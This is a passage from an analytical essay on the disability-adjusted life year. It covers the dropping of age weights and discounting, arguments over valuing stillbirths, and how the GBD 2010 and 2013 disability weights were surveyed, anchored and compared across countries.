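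Arnesen and Kapiriri concluded more broadly that the standard values tended to underestimate the burden of communicable diseases and of young populations, at a time when WHO was trying to focus on the diseases of the poor. Age weights and discounting plausibly have this effect, since both reduce the loss counted when a child dies. But evidence from two conditions is weak support for a claim about whole classes of disease.

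Arnesen and Kapiriri considered the lack of transparency a deeper problem than the values. A reader told that a condition causes a million DALYs cannot tell how much of the figure comes from deaths, the number of patients, their ages, the disability weight or the definition of the condition. They proposed publishing the years lost to a disease and the years lived with it separately, with no weights or discounting. A ministry choosing between malnutrition and depression would still need a rate of exchange between them, and would have to supply its own.

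### How the GBD and WHO dropped both adjustments

The age weights were dropped before the 3% discount was. The World Bank volume containing Jamison and colleagues' 2006 chapter weighted all ages equally in its main results but kept the discount. In July 2011 the GBD 2010 team consulted 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists about the value choices in the DALY. GBD 2010, published in December 2012, used neither age weights nor discounting.

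WHO kept age weights and discounting in its own estimates up to those for 2004. In *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, Mathers and Stevens (2013) adopted the version without them for WHO because they considered it easier to explain and use. They warned readers not to compare the results directly with WHO's earlier figures.

An infant's death had counted for about 33 DALYs. In GBD 2010 it counted for 86, partly because the study also adopted a longer reference lifespan. At the current weight for moderate depression, 0.396, 33 DALYs equal about 83 years of depression and 86 DALYs equal about 217, though applying the earlier age weights to the years of depression would change the first figure somewhat. The number of years of adult depression equal to one infant death had more than doubled, and none of that increase came from a change in the disability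 weight.

Murray and his colleagues now described the DALY as "a strict summary measure of population health", and the same edition limited the disability weights to health rather than welfare. If the DALY only measures health, its makers don't have to defend the claim that a year at 25 matters more than a year at 70, or the claim that the two matter equally.

Schroeder gives this position some support with a comparison to flat-hunting. Someone can measure the floor area of several flats without assuming that a square foot of cupboard is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen. They make that assumption only if they choose a flat on floor area alone. Similarly, a DALY without age weights can be neutral about the value of years at different ages until someone uses it to make a decision.

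A ministry that ranks programmes by cost per DALY averted considers only how much health each programme buys for the money. It values a healthy year equally at three and at 80, and treats a newborn's death as worse than any adult's. Redefining the DALY therefore left its users to decide whether healthy years at different ages should count equally. They may not notice that this is their decision, because equal weights do not appear in the formula.

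The makers of the DALY also made more value choices than the word "strict" suggests. Schroeder finds at least eight across different versions of the measure. GBD 2010 switched to counting illness in the year people live with it, instead of assigning all its future effects to the year it begins, because the team thought this more useful for planning. It gave men and women the same reference lifespan, partly because society has no reason to aim lower for men's health. It also grouped diseases by their significance for public health programmes. Lung cancer ranked 22nd in the resulting list of causes, higher than any other cancer, but all cancers combined would have ranked first.

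Some users have put the discount back. A recent study from Uganda, *Cost-effectiveness results comparing heat-stable carbetocin & other uterotonics in postpartum heamorrhage prevention*, takes its disability weights from the GBD but discounts lost years of life at 3%. It also uses life expectancy in Uganda instead of the GBD's reference lifespan. A woman's loss of 45 years of life then counts as about 25 DALYs. Other users, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, set their own values for deaths at different ages. The cost of averting a DALY can therefore mean different things in two analyses, even when both use the same currency and year.

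### A weight of zero before birth

Dropping the age weights left one sharp boundary, at birth. Phillips and Millum, in *Valuing Stillbirths*, ask readers to imagine two identical fetuses at 36 weeks. One dies during labour and adds nothing to the burden of disease. The other is born alive, dies five minutes later from injuries suffered during the same kind of labour, and adds 86 DALYs, the most that any single health outcome can add. Dandona and Solberg (2023), in *Recognising stillbirth as a loss of life*, point out that the less developed baby can even count for more, since one born alive at 24 weeks who dies at once adds 86 DALYs, while one who dies in the womb at 40 weeks adds none.

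Leaving out stillbirths omits many deaths. Jamison and colleagues estimated 3.3 million stillbirths in 2001, compared with 3.9 million deaths in the first 28 days of life. Hug and You (2024), in *Global perspective on stillbirth burden and data gaps*, estimate 1.9 million in 2021. Both stillbirth figures cover roughly the last three months of pregnancy, from about 28 weeks.

Leaving stillbirths out of a cost-effectiveness calculation has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. Phillips and Millum give the example of a programme in Mwanza, Tanzania, that screened pregnant women for syphilis between 1997 and 1999 and treated those infected. Women with severe untreated infections were about 19 times as likely as uninfected women to have a stillbirth, and three times as likely to have a baby of low birth weight. The programme cost $318.37 per stillbirth averted and $451.18 per low-weight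 birth averted. Its cost per DALY was $92.56 if only low-weight births were counted, and $8.88 if each stillbirth was also counted as an infant death, then worth 32.4 DALYs.

We can use these figures to calculate the cost at weights in between. Each $1,000 spent prevented about 3.1 stillbirths, which count as 102 DALYs at full weight, and enough cases of low birth weight to avert another 10.8 DALYs.

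| Weight of a stillbirth, as a share of an infant death | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Cost per DALY averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | $92.56 |
| 0.1 | 21.0 | $48 |
| 0.3 | 41.3 | $24 |
| 1 | 112.6 | $8.88 |

A health system with a threshold of $50 per DALY would reject the programme at a weight of 0 and accept it at 0.1. An analyst who leaves stillbirths out because their correct weight is unknown has in effect given them a weight of 0, the only weight in the table that leads to rejection. Phillips and Millum report that, with stillbirths counted in full, the screening became competitive with childhood immunisation and other high-priority programmes.

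Excluding stillbirths can also make worse care look like an improvement in health. If a country cut its prenatal care so badly that babies who would have died soon after birth died in the womb instead, its measured burden would fall. Phillips and Millum concede that nobody would mistake this for progress within one country. They are more concerned that places where poor maternal care commonly leads to stillbirths will look healthier than they are. Good care can also raise the measured burden, because preventing a stillbirth adds 86 DALYs to the total if the baby dies a day later.

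### Arguments for leaving stillbirths out

One defence of excluding stillbirths is that a fetus is not yet a member of the population whose health the DALY measures. Phillips and Millum accept this for a purely descriptive statistic that states its scope, but not for a measure that guides spending. They cite Murray's early view that a measure of disease burden should take account of every health outcome that affects social welfare. The later redefinition of the DALY as a strict measure of health makes the exclusion easier to defend in theory, but it does not help a ministry that uses DALYs to choose between syphilis screening and vaccines.

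Another worry is that counting stillbirths would commit the GBD to counting miscarriages, and perhaps to treating abortion as a loss of health. It would not have to give miscarriages much weight, or any, if the value of a life rises during pregnancy. On abortion, Phillips and Millum argue that it can be permissible to cause a death that nonetheless harms the fetus. They would count only unintended deaths, since health planners are trying to prevent those. Qureshi, Millum and colleagues (2015), in *Stillbirth should be given greater priority on the global health agenda*, add that stillbirths and abortions barely overlap in practice. In the UK, fewer than 0.1% of abortions take place after 24 weeks. They also argue that women's reproductive rights include support for the pregnancies women want. The political concern remains, because people who do not accept these distinctions could quote a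 published number for the loss of a fetus.

Birth itself might also matter morally. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren held that it changes a child's relations with other people, though not the child's own capacities. Phillips and Millum reply that this could justify giving newborns more weight than fetuses, but not giving fetuses no weight at all, and that Warren herself thought sentient fetuses needed protection from harm. Birth is also a poor marker of mental development. Babies are born at different stages of gestation, so if a capacity appears at a fixed stage, some fetuses will have it before some newborns do. Phillips and Millum cite evidence that sentience, the ability to feel, begins between 20 and 30 weeks of gestation, and that even primitive self-awareness begins no earlier than two months after birth.

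These replies are strong arguments against giving stillbirths a weight of zero, but they do much less to establish the right weight, which could be anywhere from a small fraction of the weight given to an infant death to the same weight.

### Letting the value of a life rise gradually

Jamison and colleagues had proposed a way to choose a number in between. They multiply the years lost to a death by a factor that represents the "acquisition of life potential". The factor is 0 at 13 weeks before birth, rises to an intermediate value at birth, and reaches 1 sometime in childhood. The standard DALY is the special case in which the factor jumps from 0 to 1 at birth.

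In the version they used for their main estimates, the factor is 0.3 at birth and 1 at age five. With t as age in years, negative before birth, it is:

Before birth: 0.3 × (4t + 1)^1.67

From birth to age five: 1 − 0.7 × ((5 − t)/5)^3.33

This gives 0.09 at about six and a half weeks before birth, 0.67 at the first birthday and 0.87 at the second. A death just before or just after birth then counts for about 9 DALYs, still discounted at 3% in the chapter. The standard method with the same discount gives 0 for a death just before birth and about 30 for one just after.

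Jamison and colleagues justified the gradual rise with two ethical judgements: that a life gains value as it becomes aware of itself, and that it gains more as it forms bonds with others. The second resembles the old argument from social roles, but their factor, which they present as an alternative to age weighting, works differently. An age weight reduces the value of every year lived in early childhood, including years of illness, and these low early weights don't affect how an older person's death is counted. The new factor applies to the child's death and reduces the value of all the years the child would have had, including the adult ones. It doesn't change the value of treating a sick toddler.

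Counting stillbirths this way gives the deaths of young children less weight overall, because the reduction for newborns and infants is larger than what the stillbirths add. In low- and middle-income countries, cardiovascular disease's share of the total burden rises from 12.9% to 14.2%. Someone who wants stillbirths in the DALY to draw attention to the start of life might not welcome this version.

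Little evidence supports the value of 0.3, which makes a death at 20 about three times as bad as a death at birth. A US Institute of Medicine committee judged in 1985 that the ratio should be about two, and preliminary trade-off studies by one of the chapter's authors suggested three or four. Surveys of the public had compared deaths in middle and old age but not deaths near birth. Jamison and colleagues concluded that no defensible estimate, or even range, was available. The DALY without age weights or discounting makes the newborn's death worse than the death at 20, contrary to all of these judgements.

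Philosophers have argued about whether a gradual rise makes sense in principle. On the standard "comparativist" view, death is bad because of the good things the person would otherwise have had, so a newborn who dies loses more than a 20-year-old. On Jeff McMahan's "gradualist" view, the harm also depends on the mental development of the one who dies. A newborn has barely any awareness of a future, so losing it harms the newborn less than the same loss would harm a young adult. In *Age and Death*, Millum (2015) defends gradualism and argues that two prominent criticisms of it rest on misreadings of McMahan.

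Millum also considers whether a gradualist can compare death with illness coherently. The figures from Jamison and colleagues show why this is hard. Suppose a newborn will live 80 years with a condition whose disability weight is 0.5. Without discounting, the condition causes a loss of 40 DALYs. If the newborn dies instead, and the death counts at 0.3, the loss is 0.3 × 80 = 24 DALYs. The lifelong disability then looks worse than death, even though a year lived at a weight of 0.5 is supposed to be well worth having.

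Millum argues that this criticism fails too, but that people choosing between saving very young children's lives and treating their non-fatal diseases can learn from it. A gradualist could say that the disability will burden an older child and then an adult, whose interests are fully developed, while an early death leaves no such person to be burdened. This makes the two numbers coherent, but it also means that preventing a lifelong disability in one newborn can rank above saving another newborn's life, which many parents and doctors would find hard to accept.

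Phillips and Millum's own, more cautious proposal for stillbirths would begin counting unintended deaths at 28 weeks, when a fetus is likely to be sentient, and give them more weight as development continues. They note that the same mental capacities appear in philosophical accounts of what humans owe to other animals. They also point out that a scale based strictly on mental capacity might give the least weight to the fetuses most in need of help, because malnutrition is a leading risk factor for stillbirth and can also slow brain growth.

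### Stillbirths in current practice

Calls to count stillbirths have continued since 2006. In 2010 an ethics review, *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)*, warned that listing stillbirths separately from DALYs could lead funders to take them less seriously. It also considered counting only the harm to the mother, which would avoid the question of what the fetus loses, but it considered the resulting numbers too low to be an accurate measure. Qureshi and colleagues asked for stillbirths to be included in health statistics and economic evaluations, and Dandona and Solberg made the same case in 2023. In October 2025 Leisher's *Stillbirths must be part of the conversation on newborn health* still described stillborn babies as typically excluded from counts of child deaths.

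The GBD now estimates the number of stillbirths. *Global, regional, and national stillbirths at 20 weeks' gestation or longer* (Comfort, McHugh and colleagues, 2024) covers 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2021. These estimates appear as a separate count of deaths, so the GBD does not have to assign a stillbirth a value in DALYs.

Analysts who evaluate programmes in pregnancy have to decide for themselves what value to give a stillbirth. *Ignored and undervalued in public health*, a review of the weights used in economic evaluations of syphilis, found 15 evaluations that measured their main outcome in DALYs. Thirteen of them assigned a value to stillbirth, always either 0 or 1.

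## The 2010 revision: asking 30,000 people who is healthier

The GBD 2010 team also replaced the disability weights. Ten medical experts had produced the 1996 set. For the new one, 30,230 people read short descriptions of two strangers and said which was healthier. Salomon, Vos and colleagues reported in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012) that people in very different countries largely agreed.

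People who had never been to school could answer this question, so the researchers could survey villages as well as universities. The anchor, which relates the answers to death, came from a second, harder question that the researchers asked only some of the online participants.

### The people and the descriptions

Interviewers surveyed randomly chosen households in five countries between October 2009 and June 2010. A web survey open to any adult ran from July 2010 to May 2011.

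| Survey | Area | People | No schooling | Higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | One rural subdistrict | 2,610 | 43% | 4% |
| Indonesia | Three provinces | 2,430 | 7% | 35% |
| Peru | Metropolitan Lima | 2,926 | 1% | 41% |
| Tanzania | Pemba Island | 2,613 | 35% | 1% |
| USA | Whole country, by telephone | 3,323 | Under 1% | 62% |
| Web | 167 countries | 16,328 | Under 1% | 93% |

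The household surveys reached 13,902 people. In the four countries with face-to-face interviews, 93% of those selected took part, a very high rate for this kind of survey. The web respondents selected themselves, and 44% of them lived in the United States. Many heard of the survey through scientific journals, conferences or the researchers' professional contacts.

The GBD 2010 team had reduced the consequences of 289 diseases and injuries to 220 health states. Disease experts helped write a lay description of each state, covering the main symptoms and what the person could no longer do. The descriptions usually left out the name of the disease. A person with metastatic cancer, for example, was described as someone who "has severe pain, extreme fatigue, weight loss and high anxiety".

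Each household respondent compared 15 random pairs from a pool of 108 states. The researchers chose states that could plausibly last a lifetime and that they could describe in 35 words or fewer. They left short illnesses and states that needed longer descriptions to the web survey, so household respondents, including those in Zakiganj and Pemba, were never asked about roughly half of the states. The surveys produced 379,492 comparisons in total.

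### Lost health instead of lost welfare

The 1996 weights included some of the social disadvantage that comes with a condition. In 2010 the researchers tried to remove that part by asking respondents who was healthier, rather than who was worse off or whose life they would rather have.

Salomon and colleagues gave two main reasons. The first is that health has a special standing in law and politics, since most governments have ratified treaties that include a right to health and 135 national constitutions mention it. The second is that lost health is better suited to a universal measure. An injury can ruin a family in a country without disability insurance and only inconvenience one in a country that has it, but the loss of health is the same in both.

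Erik Nord, who had attacked the 1996 method with Trude Arnesen, also criticised the 2010 method. Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, argued that "health" has no clear meaning as a single dimension on which to compare pain, deafness, psychosis and death. He also expected a bias towards conditions that people associate with being ill. In ordinary speech, a man with a fever is ill, while a man who lost a leg years ago may be in excellent health. Respondents asked which man is healthier may reasonably pick the second without thinking that losing a leg is less bad than having a fever.

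Some of the 2010 weights fit this prediction. A moderate bout of infectious disease has a weight of 0.053, and the long-term loss of a leg, with treatment, has a weight of 0.021, so a year of the infection counts as about two and a half times as much health loss as a year without the leg. This is weak evidence of bias, because a person who walks well on an artificial leg may have lost little function. The respondents' answers do not show which explanation is correct.

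Two members of the GBD 2010 team, Salomon and Theo Vos, later helped repeat the survey in Europe. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, found that their respondents gave profound intellectual disability a lower weight than back pain. They called this counterintuitive and conceded that Nord's point about "being ill" might explain it. They also suggested that the descriptions were too short, or that leaving out the condition's name had affected respondents' answers.

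Kristin Voigt and Nicholas King gave a mixed verdict in *Disability weights in the global burden of disease 2010 study* (2014). They later joined a team that tested whether the descriptions had separated health from everything else. In *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease on judgments*, King, Harper and colleagues (2018) pointed out that only some GBD descriptions included social or psychological effects. The description of treated epilepsy mentioned "some anxiety about future episodes", whereas the one for asthma listed only symptoms and their effects on sleep and daily activities, although people with asthma also worry about the next attack.

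The team wrote two versions of each of 36 descriptions, one with such details and one without, and had 1,592 people recruited online rate them from 0 (worst possible health) to 100 (best). On average, the added details lowered the rating by only 0.78 points. The drop was larger for mild conditions (about 1.7 points) and for details about looking after children (2.1 points). Some ratings changed much more, and in opposite directions. The extra details lowered the rating of a moderate brain injury by 9.1 points and raised the rating of kidney dialysis by 5.2.

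This is reassuring about the set as a whole, but not about any single weight. The rating exercise also shows how little can be learned from a ranking about the distances between conditions. Respondents rated impotence the mildest of the 36 conditions, at about 69 out of 100. Read directly as a disability weight, that rating would be 0.31, about 16 times the GBD 2010 weight of 0.019, even though both methods put the condition at the mild end.

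### Patients, professionals or the public

The 2010 revision surveyed the general public rather than two groups who know more about illness. Patients know their own condition best, but they usually know little about the others on the list, so they find it hard to compare them. Salomon and colleagues also worried that people who have adapted to a chronic condition would underestimate the health they had lost.

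Whether adaptation is a source of error depends on what the weight measures. A woman who has built a good life with paraplegia loses less welfare to it than she did in the first year, so the low weight she gives it may be right if the weight measures welfare. But her legs work no better than before, so her contentment is irrelevant if the weight measures health. The researchers chose health, which gave them a reason to set patients' judgements aside.

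Some researchers still prefer to start from patients. In *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) derived injury weights from 29,770 injured people's reports of their own health on the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire. These reports show what happened to people after an injury, so nobody has to judge a description of a typical case.

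The 1996 study used health professionals because they can compare many conditions. But a doctor who reads about one condition may also think of the others that usually come with it, and so overestimate its severity. The main argument for asking the public was that weights that inform public policy should reflect the public's views, including those of people whom earlier exercises had left out.

This argument is in some tension with the decision to measure only health. If the severity of a health state is a fact about the body, a vote is an odd way to determine it, and experts might do better. If severity is a judgement about which losses matter most, the public has a strong claim to make it, but then the weights contain values as well as measurements. Salomon and colleagues wanted the weights to reflect "a broad social understanding of the relative importance" of different aspects of health,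 which is closer to the second view, although the description of the DALY as a strict measure of health suggests the first.

### Turning disagreement into distance

A single answer only ranks two health states, so the researchers used the amount of disagreement between respondents to estimate how far apart the states were. As Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) explained in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, people are likely to disagree about which state is worse when the two cause similar losses of health, but nearly everyone will give the same answer when one loss is much larger.

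Probit regression is a standard way to put this into numbers. Every state gets a value on a scale of health, and the chance that people choose state A as healthier than state B depends only on the difference between their values:

Chance of choosing A = Φ(value of A − value of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a point. A difference of 0 gives a chance of 50%, 0.5 gives 69%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the choices.

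Suppose 69% of people think A is healthier than B, and 69% think B is healthier than C. Each gap is 0.5, so the gap between A and C is 1, and 84% of people should think A is healthier than C. Because respondents compared random pairs, researchers could check for this consistency across the whole list. They found a good deal of it, though responses were noisiest in Bangladesh.

The method assumes that people disagree because the losses are close in size, but they can disagree for other reasons. One respondent may think constant pain is far worse than severe memory loss, and another may think the reverse. If the public splits evenly between these views, the method gives the two states the same value, even though everyone thinks the gap is large. The method can also overstate a small difference when two descriptions differ in only one detail. Almost everyone will say that a person with one seizure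 a month is healthier than a person with two, however small they think the difference is.

Random pairing limits this problem, because each state is compared with many others and no single pair determines its value. But it cannot show that the resulting distances between states match the size of the losses people had in mind. Nord objected that nobody had validated the step from ordered answers to weights, or explained it well enough for readers to judge it. The 2015 account partly answers the complaint about explanation, but validating the step would take independent evidence of how large people think the differences are.

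The researchers did run two narrower tests. In the first, 7,810 people were asked about the same pair at the beginning and end of the questionnaire, and 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some reversals are harmless, since a person who finds two conditions equally bad has no reason to stick to one answer. In the second, the researchers compared versions where both conditions lasted a lifetime with versions where both lasted a week. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.98, which supports using one weight for a condition however long it lasts.

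### The anchor

Probit values have no natural zero and no point that represents death. To place them on the scale from 0 to 1, the researchers added "population health equivalence" questions to one of the four versions of the web survey, which about 4,000 people received. The questions covered 30 of the 220 health states.

The European replication used the same web questionnaire, in which respondents said which of two health programmes had produced the greater health benefit overall. One programme prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevented a larger number from getting an illness that is not fatal but causes a particular health problem for life. The larger number was chosen at random from 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000.

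As in the 1996 cure question, the programmes are equally good when N × w = 1,000, where N is the number of people and w is the weight of the lifelong problem. A person who prefers the second programme at N = 5,000 therefore implies a weight above 0.2, and a person who prefers the first at N = 2,000 implies a weight below 0.5. The revision dropped the life-extension question and the requirement to make two answers agree, the features to which Arnesen and Nord had objected most.

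The researchers now had a probit value and a rough disability weight for each of the 30 states. They converted these weights to logits, ln(w/(1 − w)), and fitted a straight line relating the logits to the probit values. The line gave a weight for every other state. A final averaging step, which used the variation between surveys, produced the published figures.

Everything the 220 weights imply about death depends on two numbers, the height and slope of a straight line, which the researchers estimated from the answers of about 4,000 people. Moving the line up or down multiplies the odds, w/(1 − w), by the same factor for every state. The table shows roughly what the weights would be if a different group of respondents had produced odds half or twice as large.

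| Health state | Published weight, GBD 2010 | With half the odds | With twice the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.756 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Moderate depression | 0.406 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Moderate anaemia | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.110 |
| Mild anaemia | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |

All three columns have the same order and fit the 379,492 comparisons equally well. But a lost year of life equals 17 years of moderate anaemia in the first column, 33 in the second and nine in the third. The mild weights change almost in proportion to the odds, while the severe ones change proportionally less because they are closer to the upper limit of 1. Changing the anchor would therefore also shift the balance between common mild conditions and rare severe ones.

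The anchor is weakest for mild states. The largest number in the questions was 10,000, which corresponds to a weight of 0.1. Respondents who reason as the formula requires will always choose the life-saving programme over preventing a state they weight below 0.1, whether they would give it 0.09 or 0.005. The weights at that end of the scale therefore come mostly from the shape of the fitted curve. Of the 220 states, 58 (26%) have weights below 0.05, and many of these weights are far lower than in the earlier set.

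The published uncertainty intervals are wide, running from 0.276 to 0.551 for moderate depression, for example. The household surveys did not ask respondents to weigh illness against death, so the intervals leave out any differences between the five samples in how they would do so.

### How far the countries agreed

The researchers ran the probit regression separately on each survey and compared the resulting values with those from the pooled data. The correlation was 0.9 or higher for every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These figures are slightly inflated because the pooled data included each survey's own answers. The direct comparison between the web survey and Pemba Island avoids that problem, and the correlation was still 0.89, even though 93% of the web respondents had higher education, compared with 1% of those on Pemba.

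Low schooling alone therefore doesn't explain the result in Bangladesh. The answers there were noisier, but noise and real disagreement both lower a correlation, and the figure of 0.75 doesn't show how much of each there was.

Salomon and colleagues called their findings "compelling evidence" against the prevailing view that judgements of disability must vary widely between cultures. Üstün and colleagues had supported that view in 1999, when a ranking exercise with 241 informants in 14 countries found differences large enough to question a universal set of weights. The numbers in the two studies differ less than the conclusions do. The average correlation in the 1999 study was 0.76, almost the same as the later study's figure for Bangladesh, though the 1999 figure compares groups' rankings with one another and the later one compares probit values with a pooled result.

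The 2010 study had far larger samples and sampled households at random, so it is better evidence about ordinary people in the places it covered. Salomon and colleagues suggested that using small groups of selected informants had exaggerated the differences between countries. They also thought that asking about health instead of welfare, and describing symptoms without naming the disease, might have increased agreement. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

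The descriptions may also have increased agreement by leaving out much of what varies from place to place, such as whether neighbours shun a person with the condition. Salomon and colleagues acknowledged that such short descriptions could exaggerate consistency, but said they could also understate it if people filled the gaps with what they knew from home.

Nord thought the claim of international agreement "clearly overstated". *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012) is more careful than its title. It says that five household surveys were not a random sample of the world, and that broad agreement could hide large differences over particular conditions. It also says that the study could not determine whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal outcomes. IHME's online summary of the paper went further and described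 a nearly universal construct of human health.

Strong evidence suggests that people agree on how to rank conditions by severity. But two countries could rank all 220 health states identically and still disagree by a factor of two about how many years of anaemia equal a lost year of life.

### The anchor fails in Europe

The 2013 European surveys were a chance to see how more typical people would answer the harder question. Haagsma and colleagues surveyed 30,660 people aged 18 to 65 in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They recruited from existing internet panels and matched each country's sample to its population by age, sex and education.

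The simple comparisons worked again, with correlations between pairs of countries ranging from 0.86 to 0.94. The questions about programmes did not work. If a state has a weight between 0.1 and 0.67, everyone who follows the formula should choose the life-saving programme when the alternative helps 1,500 people, and the alternative when it helps 10,000. But raising the number from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share choosing the alternative by only 12 percentage points among people with the least education, 16 in the middle group and 19 among the most educated. The answers also varied surprisingly little between mild and severe conditions.

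Haagsma and colleagues took this as a sign that many people had answered at random. That is plausible, since the question is abstract and the panel members had less reason to take care than volunteers who had sought out a survey about global health. But it may not explain every such answer. Someone who believes that preventing deaths always comes first will choose the same programme at 1,500 and at 10,000, answering carefully but on a principle that the formula does not allow. Like the people in the American Midwest who valued saving disabled and healthy lives equally, some respondents may have cared about something other than total health. The researchers would need to know respondents' reasons to distinguish confused answers from principled ones.

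Haagsma and colleagues rejected the answers as a basis for the scale and matched their comparisons to the GBD 2010 weights instead. The resulting European weights fell within the 2010 uncertainty intervals for 82% of the states shared by the two studies. This agreement provides little evidence about trade-offs with death, because the 2010 weights had supplied the scale. The researchers stated that their study contained no new information on that point.

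For the 2013 revision, Salomon and colleagues pooled the comparisons from both projects, which doubled the number of people who had compared health states. But they kept the 2010 anchor to death, which came from about 4,000 web respondents. The current weight for moderate depression dates from this revision.

How serious this is depends on why the volunteers' answers looked better. They may have understood the question and thought about it, and their answers could then be a fair guide to what others would say with more time and help. Or educated people with an interest in global health may be more likely to think that the best programme is the one that produces the most health in total. In that case, the anchor reflects that group's values, and the other respondents' answers don't affect it. Haagsma and colleagues considered using time trade-offs or standard gambles, but thought these were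 also unsuited to a web survey of the public. They also considered asking health professionals to reset the scale, but acknowledged that the weights would then no longer entirely reflect the public's views.

### Cape Town, Wuhan and South Korea

Researchers elsewhere have since collected their own weights, and their results support the shared ranking of conditions more than the shared numbers. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (2016) compared weights from a poor part of Cape Town with the GBD 2010 set. The correlation was only moderate, and some weights differed greatly. Ear pain had a weight of 0.486 in Cape Town and 0.018 in GBD 2010, so a lost year of life would equal about two years of ear pain by the first weight and about 56 years by the second. The study concluded that its findings did not entirely support universal weights.

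The Cape Town figure makes ear pain almost half as bad as death, which is hard to believe even where people struggle to get treatment, so it may reflect the survey as much as local values. But the same doubt applies to any weight based on people's answers to a short description. Researchers who trust the method only when its results match the global set will never find a real difference in local values.

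Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China*, followed the GBD method closely, with 5,750 respondents and 206 health states. Unlike the Europeans, they anchored their weights with their own respondents' answers to the population health questions, though again only web respondents had answered them. Their weights had a correlation of 0.88 with the GBD 2013 set, but some individual weights still differed.

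| Health state | GBD 2013 | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure, on dialysis | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.451 | 0.290 |
| Fatigue, unstable mood and insomnia after an infection | 0.219 | 0.065 |
| Terminal illness, with medication | 0.540 | 0.568 |
| Terminal illness, without medication | 0.569 | 0.344 |

Liu and colleagues sorted the descriptions by symptom, using eleven categories from *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), a Japanese survey of 37,318 people. States that involved mental symptoms or fatigue had lower weights in Wuhan than in the GBD, while those that involved disfigurement or drug use had higher weights. A planner in Wuhan who used the GBD weights would therefore put more money into depression and less into disfiguring disease than one who used the local weights.

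Some of the Wuhan results seem to reflect problems with the survey. Few people can really think that a dying person is much worse off with medication than without it. The city's first COVID-19 lockdown also fell between the household interviews, which ended on 11 January 2020, and the web survey, which began that May. The people who supplied the anchor had just lived through an epidemic, which may have affected how they compared preventing deaths with preventing illness. The study cannot show whether it did.

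A paired-comparison survey in South Korea produced even larger differences in the weights. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (2016) gives mild hearing loss a weight of 0.138, nearly 28 times the 0.005 in GBD 2010. In both sets, though, mild hearing loss has a lower weight than moderate hearing loss.

### Calls for a wider say

Critics still object that the weights come from the wrong people, even though the expert panels are gone. Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, accept that the 2010 surveys were a real advance, but describe the judgement behind the weights as "partially but not fully democratised". They cite the Cape Town results as evidence that the revised weights still differ from the preferences of poor communities. They also cite a study of hospital treatments in India in which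 the choice of weights changed the estimated benefit, and so could change which treatments looked most cost-effective.

They also object to who controls the work. The Gates Foundation gave IHME $105 million and later $279 million, and uses DALYs to guide and evaluate its own grants. It also paid for the 2010 survey. This is a good reason to have independent groups check the weights, but it isn't evidence that any particular weight is wrong.

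Abdi and colleagues want people in low- and middle-income countries, disability advocates and community representatives to help revise the weights. The 2010 surveys included thousands of people in poorer countries, but asked them only who was healthier. Letting them help set the anchor too would mean asking how much illness is as bad as a death, and the European surveys suggest that a short online form will not get usable answers to that question. Interviewers would probably need to spend much longer with each person, explaining the trade-off and recording the reasons given. That would cost more per person and reach fewer people. Interviewers would also face the same problem as the Geneva panel, of helping people think through a trade-off without leading them to the answer the method requires.

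## Blindness, deafness and paralysis: weights that moved with the wording

The 2010 revision cut the disability weight for blindness from 0.60 to 0.195 and the weight for infertility from 0.18 to 0.011. The weights for complete deafness and treated paraplegia fell even closer to zero than the weight for blindness. The next revision, for GBD 2013, barely changed the weights for blindness and infertility but made those for deafness and paraplegia more than six times as large. Between the two revisions, WHO adopted its own weights for several of these conditions.

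| Condition | Earlier weight | GBD 2010 (95% interval) | GBD 2013 (95% interval) | WHO, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 (0.132–0.272) | 0.187 (0.124–0.260) | 0.338 |
| Infertility, no previous child | 0.18 | 0.011 (0.005–0.021) | 0.008 (0.003–0.015) | 0.056 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.33 | 0.033 (0.020–0.052) | 0.215 (0.144–0.307) | 0.281 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.57 | 0.047 (0.029–0.072) | 0.296 (0.198–0.414) | 0.047 |

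The earlier weight for spinal injury comes from a Dutch study that used the 1996 GBD method.

### Why the weights fell in 2010

The 2010 revision changed the respondents, the question and the definition of what the weights measured. Nobody tested these changes one at a time, so how much each one lowered the weight for blindness is unknown. Salomon and colleagues suggested that narrowing the definition to lost health explained part of the fall.

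That explanation fits infertility best. The lay description was of a person who wants a child and has a fertile partner, but the couple cannot conceive. Such a person may be very unhappy but physically well, so a respondent asked who is healthier has little reason to count infertility as a large loss. About five and a half years of infertility equalled one lost year of life at the earlier weight, compared with about 91 years at the later weight of 0.011.

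The earlier weight was also imprecise because it was the single value used for every condition in the third of the Geneva panel's seven classes. The median weight for infertility was only 0.09 among the 192 people who did the same exercise elsewhere, so a more exact version of the old method might have lowered the weight too.

The definition does not explain the results for deafness nearly as well. Blindness and deafness are both losses of a sense, and people with either can otherwise be healthy. The 2010 surveys used the same question for both, but blindness received about six times the weight of complete deafness.

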